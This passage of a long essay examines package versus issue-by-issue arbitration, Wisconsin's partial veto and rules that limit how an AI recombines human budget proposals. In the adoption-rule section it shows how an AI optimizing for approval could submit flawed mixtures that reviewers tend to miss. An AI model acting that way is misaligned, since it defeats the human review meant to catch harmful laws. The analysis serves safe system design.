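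If the union raises its demand by a dollar, it gains 50 cents on average, because it wins half the time. But the midpoint between the offers also rises by 50 cents, which lowers the union's chance of winning by about 0.02 percentage points, and each loss costs it the whole gap between the offers. The gain and the loss balance when each offer is $1,253 from the expected figure, so neither side can then do better by changing its offer.

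With two issues of this kind, the issue-by-issue rule creates two separate contests, and each side makes an offer $1,253 from the expected figure in both. Under the package rule, the arbitrator judges each offer by how close the whole package is to their own view. Surprises on the two issues partly cancel, so the fair total is more predictable relative to its size than either part, and an extreme package is more likely to lose. How much this restrains the parties depends on the correlation between the arbitrator's views on the two issues.

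| Correlation between the issues | Distance on each issue, issue by issue | Distance on each issue, whole package |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | $1,253 | $886 |
| 0.5 | $1,253 | $1,085 |
| 0.9 | $1,253 | $1,222 |

Powers proves the result only for two issues. If the same calculation holds for 20 uncorrelated issues, package offers would be about 22% as extreme as separate offers. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be 72% as extreme.

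The critics of the package rule are partly right, though. Suppose the arbitrator's view has a standard deviation of $3,000 on one issue and $1,000 on the other, with almost no correlation between them. Separate offers then lie $3,760 and $1,253 from the expected figures, while package offers lie about $1,980 away on both issues. The total is lower with packages, but each side makes a more extreme demand on the more predictable issue and hides it in an otherwise moderate package.

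Powers also argues that package awards vary more, which gives the two sides a stronger reason to settle before arbitration. With equal standard deviations, the variance of the total award is at most about 14% higher by his formulas, so the added incentive is fairly weak. Donald Wittman's 1986 paper *Final-Offer Arbitration* gives conditions for an equilibrium with any number of issues. According to Powers, Wittman also showed that more risk-averse parties make less extreme offers.

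This model leaves out the strongest reason to keep a package whole, which is that the sides can trade concessions across issues. It assumes that both sides value every issue identically, so a dollar of wages costs the employer exactly what the union gains, and they have nothing to trade. *Multidimensional Arbitration* (Deck, Pecorino and Powers, 2025) lets the sides value the issues differently. In theory, both sides then do better on average under the package rule than under issue-by-issue or conventional arbitration.

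A laboratory experiment supported this. Under the package rule, participants asked for more on the issue they valued most and conceded more on the other. Their payoffs were higher than under the two alternatives, but by less than the theory predicted. In another experiment, reported in Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler's *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, people bargained directly over several issues, and beneficial agreements depended heavily on whether they could make deals on bundles.

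The field evidence is more about the skill of the people who write offers. A 1977 New Jersey law allowed police and firefighters' disputes to go to arbitration. If the two sides could not agree on a procedure, the arbitrator had to choose one side's economic offers as a whole package and decide the other items one at a time. In *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents*, Ashenfelter and Dahl studied wage cases over the 18 years of the programme and found that parties wrote worse offers on their own than with expert help. People who write budgets would have the same reason to hire someone who knows how the AI scores provisions, or to test their drafts on a similar AI.

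### Why authors stop offering concessions

A party that gives way on one issue usually wants something in return. If an arbitrator or an AI can accept the concession but refuse what the party wanted for it, the party may regret having offered it. An example with budgets shows how splitting packages this way can make everyone worse off, even if the AI judges every provision correctly.

Suppose Author 4 represents a region with the only suitable place for a hazardous-waste site. Nobody can build the site without the region's offer. The region would suffer from the site but would accept it in exchange for a railway that costs the rest of the country more than the region gains.

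| Provisions adopted | Rest of the country | Author 4's region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste site and railway | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Waste site only | +8 | −3 | +5 |
| Railway only | −6 | +4 | −2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the AI must choose whole proposals, Author 4 can safely offer the site and the railway in one budget, and everyone gains if the AI picks it. An AI that may mix provisions and wants the highest total takes the site and leaves out the railway. The total rises from 3 to 5, but the region loses 3. Next time, Author 4 offers neither, and the total falls to zero. The AI's score is correct and omits no harm, so the fall to zero comes entirely from Author 4 no longer offering the provisions.

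An AI that mixes provisions at random is as likely to draw the demand as the concession, so random mixing does not cause this problem by itself. Suppose scores run from 1 to 10, as in the earlier example, and the waste-site provision has the highest score of the ten on its matter while the railway provision has the lowest of the ten on its matter. The region's expected gain from offering both then depends on how the AI selects.

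| Rule | Chance of the site | Chance of the railway | Region's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery over whole proposals | 10% | 10% | +0.1 |
| Lottery over mixtures | 10% | 10% | +0.1 |
| Best half of mixtures | 12.8% | 7.2% | −0.1 |
| Best half on each matter | 20% | 0% | −0.6 |

Even a quantilizer that keeps the best half of all mixtures, the mildest selection considered so far, makes the offer a losing one for the region. With whole proposals, the same selection would give the region an expected gain of 0.2 if Author 4's budget is among the best five, and zero otherwise. The region can't lose in that case because nobody can separate the site from the railway.

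The quantilizer's guarantee doesn't protect against this, because it limits harm only relative to the pool's average. If a change of rule leads authors to withdraw their concessions, the pool gets worse, and so does that average. The comparisons of whole proposals and mixtures in earlier sections therefore make mixing look somewhat better than it is.

Authors could also respond in useful ways. Someone who knows that a pension may be combined with any tax rule might fund it through a contribution written into the same provision, which would remove some of the clashes that make mixtures dangerous. Author 4 could write that the region accepts the waste site only if the government builds the railway, which protects the deal as long as the AI can't cut the condition. Others might exploit the rule by making each provision look cheap on its own and moving its cost to a part of the budget that the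 AI is likely to discard.

### Wisconsin's partial veto

Some bargains do not deserve protection. Suppose three regions share all public spending equally, and two of them each want a project that costs 9 and is worth 7 to its own region. If they vote for each other's projects, each pays 6 and receives 7, while the third region pays 6 and receives nothing. The two regions each come out ahead by 1, but the country as a whole loses 4. Legislators call this *logrolling*, and an executive could prevent the loss by striking out both projects.

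Wisconsin gave its governor such a power in 1930. Until then, a governor who disliked one item in a spending bill had to accept it or veto the entire bill. According to a memorandum by the Wisconsin Legislature (2025), voters appear to have approved the change because legislators were combining many subjects in omnibus bills. The new text let the governor approve an appropriation bill "in whole or in part". According to *LeMieux v. Evers*, a State Democracy Research Initiative page about its brief in a later court case, many other states have a similar power, but none interprets it as broadly.

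The broad reading rests on the word "part", which Wisconsin's governors came to apply to single words, digits and letters. They could spell new words by striking letters, a practice that became known as the "Vanna White" veto, after the television presenter who turns over letters on *Wheel of Fortune*. Voters banned it in 1990 (CSG Midwest, *Extent of Wisconsin governors’ veto authority again in hands of voters*, 2026), but governors could still strike whole words.

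Ballotpedia (2025) reports that in 2005, Governor Jim Doyle kept 20 words of a 752-word section and made them into a sentence that moved $427 million from the transportation fund to the general fund to support schools. Critics called this the "Frankenstein" veto. There are about 10<sup>39</sup> ways to keep 20 words out of 752, nearly all of them nonsense, compared with the 10<sup>20</sup> packages in the budget example. In 2008, 70.6% of voters approved an amendment that stopped governors from combining parts of two or more sentences into a new one.

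Neither amendment mentioned numbers. In 2023, legislators passed a budget that raised the limit on school districts' revenue by $325 per pupil in each of two years. Governor Tony Evers struck the "20" and the hyphen from "2024-25", which left "2425". Deleting those three characters extended the increases from two years to 402. If they all took effect, they would raise the limit by a total of $130,650 per pupil, before inflation. The state Senate voted to override the veto, but the Assembly never held an override vote.

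Two taxpayers asked the Wisconsin Supreme Court to overturn the veto. They argued that 402 years can't be "part" of two years, and that the ban on making new words by striking letters also covered making new numbers by striking digits. The court rejected both arguments four to three in April 2025. Karofsky (2025) wrote the main opinion in *LeMieux v. Evers* and noted that the taxpayers had not asked the court to overrule its precedents. WPR's *Wisconsin Supreme Court upholds Evers 400 year veto* (2025) reports that justices had earlier called the veto "extreme" and "outrageous".

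In its ruling, the court told legislators how they could respond, including by putting policies in bills that spend no money. McCarthy (2025), in *Developments in the Governor's Partial Veto Authority*, describes a second case from the same term in which this approach worked. Legislators had put $50 million for a literacy programme in the state budget and created the programme in a separate act. A third bill set up two accounts for the money but appropriated $0. Evers used the partial veto to merge the two accounts into one. The court held unanimously that a bill which sets aside no money is not an appropriation bill, so the governor could not veto it in part. The two accounts therefore stood as written.

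Legislators can therefore protect the wording of a programme by putting its funding in a separate bill. But a governor who dislikes the programme can still veto the funding, leaving an office with nothing to spend. An author who wants to protect one provision from an AI that mixes budgets may likewise have to separate it from the rest of the proposal.

Legislators have also used constitutional amendments, which a Wisconsin governor can't veto. Two successive legislatures and then the voters must approve an amendment. During Evers's eight years in office, voters approved nine of 12 amendments, according to WXPR's *Two Republican constitutional amendments pass, one fails. Here’s what that means* (2026). One of the nine, prompted in part by the 402-year veto, set a new limit on the partial veto. It passed on 3 November 2026 with 50.7% of the vote, according to Isthmus' *2-1 count on constitutional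 referendums* (2026).

The wording, printed in the Village of Somers' *Type C Notice of Referendum* (2026), forbids governors to use the partial veto to create or increase a tax or fee, or to authorize anyone else to do so. Governors got around the limits of 1990 and 2008, which banned particular ways of cutting a text, by finding other ways to cut it. Because the new limit bans a result regardless of the method, it seems likely to work better against tax increases, but it would not stop a deletion that extends a programme for 400 years without raising a tax.

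The famous vetoes are a small share of the total. Over 30 years, Wisconsin governors issued an average of 137 partial vetoes per budget, and 242 when the other party controlled the legislature, according to WisPolitics' *Wisconsin guvs have issued an average of 137 partial vetoes*. Many of these probably just removed an item, as voters intended in 1930. But the difference suggests that governors use the power more when they disagree with the people who wrote the text. An AI would have a similar reason to take human proposals apart if its score differed from the aims of the people who wrote them.

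### A winning combination that nobody voted for

Voters can also produce a package that nobody wanted, even with no governor or arbitrator involved. In a 1998 paper, *The paradox of multiple elections*, Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker showed that when people vote separately on several proposals, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest voters chose.

Suppose a town can afford either a new pension or a new railway, but needs a tax rise to pay for both. Three groups of equal size vote on the three measures separately.

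| | Pension | Railway | Tax rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group B | Yes | No | No |
| Group C | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Every group voted for a combination that the town can afford, but the result is a pension and a railway with no tax rise, which the town can't afford and nobody voted for. No group made a mistake, and the result on each measure matches what most voters wanted.

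In November 1990, California voters faced 28 statewide propositions. Brams and his colleagues found that, in the ballots they examined, no voter was on the winning side of every proposition. There are more than 268 million possible combinations of answers to 28 yes-or-no questions, so this is less surprising than it sounds. It also doesn't prove that the result was bad, because if the propositions were unrelated, voters may have been content to win on 20 of them.

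A combination that nobody chose is dangerous only when the measures depend on one another, as the pension, the railway and the tax do. The same condition separates additive costs from interaction costs. The paradox matters for an AI that mixes proposals because its operators might try to make it democratic by scoring each provision by how many people support it. The AI would then recommend the unaffordable budget, because a majority supports every line.

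Brams and his colleagues discuss one remedy, letting people vote directly on combinations. Three yes-or-no measures produce only eight combinations, and voters could approve as many of them as they like. With ten options on each of 20 matters, there would be too many combinations to list on a ballot, so somebody would first have to choose a few for people to vote on.

### AI systems that write the compromise

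Several research groups have given this task to language models. Their systems write new text instead of choosing among existing provisions.

The best known is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a decision's legitimacy depends on the reasoning behind it. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question of public policy. A language model drafts many group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows the members the statements that do best. The members write criticisms, and the system revises the statements.

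More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members tended to agree more after the process. The researchers analysed the texts and concluded that successful statements kept to the majority's position while including dissenting views.

These results measure how much people like a statement, not how well a policy would work. A group can endorse a text whose parts clash, as California's legislators did when they passed the electricity reform without a vote against it. The system also selects for predicted approval, which can be overestimated like any other score. But the selection is mild. For example, picking the best of 16 drafts applies only four bits of it. The members also read and criticize the result before anything happens.

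*Generative Social Choice*, by Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues (2023), describes a system that turns what people have written on a subject into a short list of statements, rather than one compromise. The list is meant to represent people in proportion to their numbers. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents the 20 people assigned to it. The method guarantees that no group of 20 would all rate the same unlisted statement at or above some level while all rating their assigned statements below that level.

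The proof assumes that a language model can write the best statement for any group and predict exactly how each person would rate it. Real models do this only approximately, so the guarantee depends on the quality of the model, much as a quantilizer's guarantee depends on its base distribution. In a trial with 100 Americans on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, more than 80 said that the list of five statements represented them very well. The participants judged only whether a statement expressed their opinion, and nobody had to combine the statements into a policy. The method therefore avoids clashes by leaving the disagreement unresolved.

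*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), by Eyal Briman, Ehud Shapiro and Nimrod Talmon, is closer to the budget example because it deals with writing a shared document, such as a community's constitution. Each member has an ideal text, and a language model places the texts in a space where those with similar meanings are close together. The system looks for a text that lies between several members' ideal texts and that all of those members would prefer to the existing one. If they accept it, they form a coalition, and the process continues until one text has majority support.

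The researchers tested the method on simulated members, so no real people approved or rejected the texts. The simulations show that the process can build large coalitions if people prefer texts that are closer in meaning to their own ideal. That assumption is doubtful for provisions that depend on each other, because a text between two proposals can be as useless as the half-built bridge. A language model may also place a rule that protects the auditor close to its opposite, since the two can differ by a single "not".

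Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, objects more generally that systems that summarize public opinion tend to lose uncommon views and make people appear to agree more than they do. In one invented example, 10,000 people comment on a transit plan and 200 of them worry about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary may fold their concern into a general category such as "community impact". In another, 15,000 people comment on health care and are split over whether to put rural clinics or urban hospitals first. The summary reports broad agreement on expanding "healthcare infrastructure", and neither the participants nor the organizers can easily tell that anything is missing.

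The Habermas Machine's results give some reason to think that a well-designed system can avoid this, at least in small groups whose members can object to the draft. When 15,000 people take part, hardly anyone can check how the system treated their comment. Weinberg wants independent tests of whether a system preserves dissenting and rare opinions as well as human summarizers do, and would ban public use of systems that fail. He also suggests showing participants how the system classified their comments so they can report mistakes.

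A system that only mixes provisions can't blur a disagreement in this way, because it must include one author's rule on each matter. An author who reads the result can see at once which provisions survived, though not whether they will work together. A system that merges text can adjust the provisions to fit one another, for instance by reducing the pension to what a 20% tax can pay for. This may make merging safer, but only if the system notices the clash, and the experiments described here did not test whether it does.

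### California's debate on human words

Engaged California, a state programme, uses AI to organize what residents tell the government. After the Los Angeles wildfires of early 2025, it analysed more than a thousand detailed responses about housing, insurance and future risks. A later round asked public employees how to make the government more efficient. In 2026, Californians were debating how much of the public's own language an AI should preserve. Weinberg (2026), in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*, praises the programme for keeping people's own words in the first round and for letting officials trace each recommendation in the second to specific comments and the people who made them. He argues that the public must be able to trust that an AI is passing on human concerns rather than producing its own.

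A mixed budget would easily pass this test, since every provision has an identifiable human author. But the test covers only the provisions, not the decision to combine Author 3's tax with Author 7's pension, which no person made. Keeping the human wording does preserve some useful evidence, such as what the author meant a rule to do, and reviewers can ask that author whether the rule still makes sense in the mixed budget.

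Human authorship is also becoming harder to verify. Weinberg reports that at least 20,000 AI-generated comments reached Southern California's main air pollution authority while it was considering a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. The authority dropped the plan, and the comments appear to have contributed. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon responded with Senate Bill 1159, which would exclude AI systems from the terms "person" and "member of the public" in California's public records and open meetings laws. The bill doesn't solve the problem of identifying which comments people wrote.

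The same problem would affect an AI that may choose only among human proposals. It would be worse if the AI could mix them, because a single machine-written provision would then need only a high score to get into the law.

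## Rules that limit recombination and what each preserves

A mixture of proposals can be unsafe even when every provision has a named human author, because nobody chose the combination. Operators who still want some of the benefit of recombination can allow less mixing or add checks. The bounds for the six such rules below are derived from the quantilizer's cap and elementary probability, because nobody appears to have published bounds for policy packages.

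In the running example, if 1% of unchecked pairs clash, 82% of free mixtures contain a clash, while the original budgets contain none. But the best free mixture scores 6.88 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.54 for the best original budget.

### Allow only one transplant

Under the first rule, the AI starts from one author's budget and replaces a single provision. If it moves Author 7's pension into Author 3's budget, the pension joins 19 provisions that Author 7 never saw. Author 3 has already checked the other 171 pairs. At a clash rate of 1% per pair, the chance that the pension clashes with at least one of the 19 provisions is 1 − 0.99<sup>19</sup>, or 17%.

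Each further transplant must fit both the host's remaining provisions and the earlier transplants. The table assumes every transplant comes from a different author. The scores are approximate and use the earlier model, in which each provision's score is an independent normal draw.

| Transplants | Unchecked pairs | Packages with a clash | Highest score available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 1.54 |
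| 1 | 19 | 17% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 37 | 31% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 54 | 42% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 85 | 57% | 4.3 |

A quantilizer needs a base distribution over these packages. The simplest one picks the host, the matter and the donor at random. Under it, each provision still has a one-in-ten chance of settling its matter, so the average additive cost is the same as for whole proposals. With *q* at 0.5, the chance of a clash is at most 35%.

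The rule is attractive mainly because people can check the result. A reviewer who examines ten pairs a day needs two days to check the 19 new pairs, compared with about 17 days for a typical free mixture.

The rule gives less protection against a saboteur. If any one of Author 10's provisions is enough to ruin a package, a random package is ruined whenever Author 10 is the host or the donor, which happens 20% of the time. The risk is 10% with whole proposals and 88% with free mixtures.

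The calculation also leaves out the effect of losing the rule that the transplant replaces. If Author 3 let ministers award contracts freely because a strong auditor would watch them, replacing the auditor's rule could do harm even if the new rule conflicts with no other rule. The limit also has to apply to changes measured from the original budget, not from last year's amended law.

### Give mixtures a small share of the base

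The second rule keeps free mixing but makes mixtures rare in the base distribution. The operators give a share *e* of the probability to mixtures and divide the remaining 1 − *e* equally among the ten original budgets. If *W* is the whole-proposal base and *M* is a base that contains only mixtures, the blended base is

*B*(*a*) = (1 − *e*)*W*(*a*) + *eM*(*a*)

A quantilizer makes no package more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under *B*. Adding up this limit over all mixtures gives

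chance of picking a mixture ≤ *e*/*q*

With *e* at 1% and *q* at 10%, the AI picks a mixture at most 10% of the time, even if every mixture has a higher score than every original budget. If 82% of mixtures contain a clash, the chance of a clash is at most 8.2%.

The limit reaches 100% when *q* equals *e*, so it has no effect at or below that point. If all mixtures outscore the original budgets, a quantilizer with *q* at 1% draws only from mixtures. Operators who use this rule therefore have to keep *q* well above *e*.

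The blend repairs one formal defect of the whole-proposal base. As Carey showed, no guarantee survives if an agent picks options that the base leaves out, and here every mixture has some probability. But the expected hidden cost can still be as high as

((1 − *e*) × average for original budgets + *e* × average for mixtures)/*q*

so the operators need some limit on the second average. If the worst possible hidden cost is 1,000 and they know nothing else about mixtures, mixtures could add 100 to the expected cost at these settings.

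This protection removes nearly all the benefit of mixing. Under the normal model, about one random mixture in 11 outscores the best of the ten budgets. But with *e* at 1% and *q* at 10%, the best original budget fills almost the whole top tenth of the base, so the AI picks a mixture only a little over 1% of the time and the average score is barely above 1.54.

Demski and Garrabrant compare a trusted base to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is probably safe. They also ask where trusted distributions are supposed to come from. The blend is only a partial answer. People wrote and checked the budgets that hold 99% of the probability, but nobody has inspected the other 1%, and the operators have no data for deciding how large that share should be.

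The base need not be filled with free mixtures. If single transplants make up 10% of the base and *q* is 50%, the AI picks a transplant at most 20% of the time and a clash at most 3.5% of the time.

### Check combinations in advance

The pool has 17,100 pairs and about 1.13 million triples of provisions that don't all come from one author. Experts could check these combinations before the AI chooses, and the AI would have to avoid any they rejected. Software testers have faced the same problem for decades, and one of their standard examples has the same numbers as the ten budgets.

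*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) describes a device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values. Nobody can test all 10<sup>20</sup> settings, but if every fault depends on at most *m* inputs, a tester can trigger every fault by covering every combination of values for each set of *m* inputs.

Testing one package covers many combinations of options at once. Suppose there are three matters with two options each, A and B. Four of the eight possible packages (AAA, ABB, BAB and BBA) contain every pair of options for any two matters. Testers call such a set a *covering array*. With 20 matters and ten options each, a pairwise array needs at least 100 packages, because any two matters have 100 pairs of options. A tool cited in the paper covers every pair with 180 packages.

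For the budgets, covering every pair would mean reading 180 packages, or 900,000 words. A random sample of the same size would miss about 16% of the pairs. Covering every combination of four would take around 20,000 packages, or 100 million words.

How many provisions does it take to cause harm? For software, the answer is usually few. Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies:

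- Of 109 medical device recalls with enough information, testing all pairs would have revealed 97% of the flaws. The most complex flaw needed four conditions.
- In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.
- In planning software for the Deep Space 1 spacecraft, testing all pairs found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of others.

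The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn worked, calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says nearly all failures involve one to six factors, though it does not guarantee that testers will find every defect. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* page reports no observed failures involving more than six factors.

If laws followed the same rule, an AI selecting provision by provision with *q* at 0.5 could multiply the expected harm by at most 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, instead of 1,048,576.

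There are two reasons to doubt that they do. The software researchers say their method may work less well when failures depend on a sequence of events, and a law operates through years of events. Some harms also build up across many provisions. If the state goes bankrupt only when it borrows on all 20 matters, checking six provisions at a time would not reveal the problem.

Conditions outside the text matter too. In *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type*, Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016) found that "Mandelbugs", faults that depend partly on indirect factors, involve more interacting conditions than other bugs. Testers can be confident of finding them only if those factors are present during the test. Similarly, California's frozen retail price would have passed any test that assumed cheap wholesale electricity.

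The evidence on software may also be biased towards simple faults. The medical device study had to leave out 233 of 342 recalls because the records didn't show how many conditions caused the failure, and complicated failures are probably harder to diagnose. A reviewer also can't run a budget and watch it fail, as a tester can with a program, so the reviewer has to predict what the budget would do.

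Still, some famous failures had simple causes. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because it reused software that had worked in Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew with a higher horizontal velocity, and a number in the software no longer fit the space reserved for it. A provision moved from one proposal to another could fail for the same reason, and a reviewer might catch the problem by asking what the original setting had assumed.

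Twenty reviewers could check each new pair in a few months, but the triples would take them more than 22 years at the same pace. A partial check still has some value. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes using the share of untested combinations to estimate the remaining risk. The operators could go further and forbid the AI to use any unchecked pair.

Imperfect checking weakens the result considerably. If the experts miss one clash in ten, the clash rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and about 16% of the remaining mixtures still contain a clash.

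Even perfect checking of pairs makes each mixture that passes about 5.6 times as likely, because it excludes the other 82%. Suppose that 0.1% of mixtures are ruinous because of some group of three provisions, and that all of these pass the pair check. They then make up 0.56% of the remaining mixtures, and a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 could pick one up to 5.6% of the time.

The cost in score is small. About 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> mixtures remain, and the best of them should score around 6.7.

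### Keep linked provisions together

The experts would have less to check if authors said which of their provisions depend on one another. Author 7 could declare the pension and the 50% top tax rate a block, and the AI would have to take both or neither. This rule would also protect bargains such as Author 4's waste site and railway.

The table shows what happens if every author divides the 20 matters into the same blocks, regardless of which provisions depend on each other.

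| Provisions in each block | Possible packages | Packages with a clash | Highest score available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 82% | 6.88 |
| 2 | 10<sup>10</sup> | 80% | 4.87 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 74% | 3.08 |
| 10 | 100 | 57% | 2.18 |
| 20 | 10 | 0% | 1.54 |

Blocks of this kind are a poor tradeoff. Grouping provisions in fives cuts the highest possible score by more than half but lowers the share of packages with a clash only from 82% to 74%, because most pairs still join provisions from different blocks.

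Blocks work better if they follow real dependencies, because each provision then stays with the others it needs. But a provision in a block can still be combined with a conflicting one by another author, since whoever wrote the block may never have seen the other proposals.

Authors will also divide the matters into blocks differently. If Author 7 links taxes to pensions and Author 3 links taxes to borrowing, the AI can't use both blocks, because the law would then have two tax rules.

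American legislatures have a similar device, the *inseverability clause*. When a court strikes down part of a law, it must decide whether the rest stays in force. An inseverability clause specifies that certain parts can stay in force only together. Fish (2015), in *Severability as Conditionality*, gives an example from the Social Security Amendments of 1977, in which if any provision in one subsection failed, that subsection would also stop applying to everyone else.

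Most laws don't say whether the rest should stand if a court strikes down one part, and courts have decided this inconsistently. Fish finds that the US Supreme Court sometimes asks whether the remaining provisions can work alone, sometimes whether the legislature would have passed them alone, and sometimes whether they still work as the legislature intended. In a 2012 case about the Affordable Care Act, four dissenting justices would have struck down the entire law, even its benefits for people with black lung disease, though those benefits had little to do with the disputed requirement to buy health insurance.

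Fish argues that courts should strike down a valid provision only if the legislature made it conditional on the invalid one. The condition can be explicit, or implied because the remaining text would make no sense, have no legal effect or serve no plausible purpose. A similar test would give an AI a clear default when authors are silent, but it would not catch Author 7's pension, which still makes sense and has a purpose without the tax but lacks the money.

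A stricter default might suit provisions that grant power. *Unsafe Defaults in Statutory Severability Analysis*, a blog post, argues that a grant of authority and the limits on it belong together. If a court removes a limit on the president but leaves the power, Congress will probably need a veto-proof majority to restore the limit. Operators could likewise require that any provision giving a minister new powers keep its author's safeguards when it is recombined.

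Authors can abuse the right to declare blocks. *Are inseverability clauses constitutional?* (Kameny, 2005) describes a bill in which legislators raised their own expense allowances and declared its provisions nonseverable, so a court that struck down the allowances would have voided the rest of the act. Such threats matter more if judges obey the clauses. According to a Supreme Court opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, courts now follow the text of these clauses closely.

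An author who wants a harmful provision enacted could link it to a popular one in the same way. Authors could also declare all 20 of their provisions inseparable because they dislike mixing. If every author did that, the AI would again choose among whole proposals, and the original guarantee would hold.

### Make a person adopt the mixture

Under the fifth rule, the AI may suggest any mixture, but only as a draft. The draft becomes eligible only if a person or group reads it, adopts it as their own proposal and takes responsibility for it. It then joins the pool as an eleventh budget.

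Asking the ten authors to sign one particular mixture differs from asking them to consent to mixing in general. General consent is weak for a reason Campbell (2011) gives in *Severability of Statutes*. He argues that even if a law says its parts are severable, nobody can reasonably infer that the legislature considered and approved every possible permutation. A law with 20 provisions has more than a million possible remainders, including the one in which nothing survives. A signature on one particular mixture avoids this objection.

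The adopted mixture has a probability of one in 11 under the new base distribution over whole proposals. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.5 therefore picks it at most 18% of the time, but a system that always picks the highest-scoring proposal may pick it every time. The signers have to provide most of the protection.

One objection is that the AI will look for mixtures that people will sign, and so optimize for approval. To test this, suppose that signers accept every sound mixture and miss the clash in one flawed mixture out of ten. If the AI submits random mixtures, 18% are sound and pass, while 8.2% are flawed but still pass. About 31% of the signed mixtures are then flawed, compared with 82% before review.

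The result is much worse if the AI can predict what the signers will miss. Mixtures that are flawed but acceptable to the signers make up 8.2% of the total, so 3.6 bits of selection are enough to find one every time. This can happen without any intent to deceive if the AI prefers packages with high scores and a good chance of being signed, and the score happens to favour the same flaw that the signers overlook.

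Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If each flawed draft has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one gets through is 65% with ten drafts and 90% with 22.

The silent teacher in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues is a small warning about rewarding an AI for favourable reactions. A language model that compared the two versions of the trained teacher preferred the one with the tighter limit 82% of the time. But a simple program measured the positive tone, and no real person had to approve anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about careful readers of a budget.

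The objection therefore holds for an AI that uses approval to decide what to submit, but it doesn't rule out human adoption as a check. The operators can reduce the danger by scoring mixtures without predicting who will sign and by allowing only one or two drafts. They should also avoid rewarding the AI only for mixtures that people adopt, because that would give it a reason to predict approval even if nobody asked it to.

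Along with the draft, the signers should receive a list of its unchecked pairs, which would take one reviewer about 17 days to check, and they should have the right to change the text. A signer who can explain how Author 7's pension works with Author 3's tax, or who raises the tax to pay for the pension, has done much of an author's job.

### Collect more whole proposals

The last rule is to forbid mixing and have more people write budgets. This preserves the quantilizer's original guarantee and whatever checking each author has done, and it may lower the score less than one would expect.

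With *q* at 0.1, an AI that mixes ten budgets gets an average score of 1.66. Under the same assumptions, an AI that draws from the best two of 20 whole budgets averages 1.64, and one that draws from the best three of 30 averages 1.67. As with mixtures, the expected hidden cost is at most ten times the base average, but that base average should be lower because no whole budget contains an unchecked pair. So if the operators intend to select only mildly, getting budgets from 20 more authors gives about the same average score as letting the AI choose among 10<sup>20</sup> mixtures.

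More proposals can't replace strong selection. The best of 30 budgets scores 2.04 on average, and the best of 1,000 scores 3.24. The operators would need hundreds of billions of budgets to match the best free mixture, which scores 6.88.

The new authors also have to be as careful as the old ones and write truly different budgets. Thirty budgets come to 150,000 words, which several teams of reviewers could still read closely.

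### How Congress confines its negotiators

The US Congress combines rival texts under a rule that falls between free mixing and choosing a whole proposal. When the House and the Senate pass different versions of a bill, they can send members to a *conference committee* to write a common version. Congressional Research Service's *House Conferees* (2021) describes what the House lets its negotiators do:

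- They may negotiate only on matters where the two versions differ, and in general may not change or remove text that both chambers have agreed on.
- They may not add a specific new matter that neither version contains.
- On each disputed matter, they may choose either version or something in between. The result may not be stronger than the stronger version or weaker than the weaker one.
- If only one version covers a matter, the other counts as a vote for current law.
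- They may not delete text in a way that makes the bill broader than both versions.

The last restriction addresses the trick that Wisconsin's governors used.

Recombined packages are less likely to contain a clash when the proposals share text. Suppose two authors in the running example agree on ten of the 20 matters. If the AI may choose either author's provision on each of the other ten, it has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, packages. Each author has checked their own provisions against the shared text, so the only unchecked pairs are those that combine disputed provisions from different authors. A random package has 22.5 such pairs on average. If 1% of unchecked pairs clash, about 20% of packages contain a clash, compared with about 61% when the authors disagree on all 20 matters.

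This rule limits recombination less as more proposals are collected, because each new author is likely to disagree with the others about something, and every disagreement opens another matter to negotiation. Allowing compromises between two versions also brings back the problem of the half-built bridge.

In addition to the limits, both chambers of Congress must accept or reject the negotiators' agreement without amendments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conference Committee and Related Procedures* (2018). This resembles the adoption rule, except that the people who vote on the mixture can't correct it.

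The limits are also weaker in practice than as written. Negotiators often include provisions that are entirely new or otherwise break the rules. A member's objection can defeat the whole agreement, but the House often waives such objections in advance. Congressional Research Service's *Resolving Legislative Differences in Congress* notes that conference committees have also become rare, with fewer than five in each recent Congress.

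A computer could easily check whether an AI has changed agreed text or added a provision from outside the pool. It is harder to stop the government from waiving the limit when the AI offers a forbidden package with an unusually high score.

### The six rules in the running example

Operators can also combine the rules. If the AI is limited to one transplant and experts catch nine in ten clashes among the 19 new pairs, the chance that a clash remains falls from 17% to about 1.9%. The figures in the table are for each rule on its own and are based on a clash rate of 1% and authors who remove every clash from their own budgets.

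| Rule and setting | Chance of a clash before the AI selects | Highest score available | What the rule preserves | How it fails |
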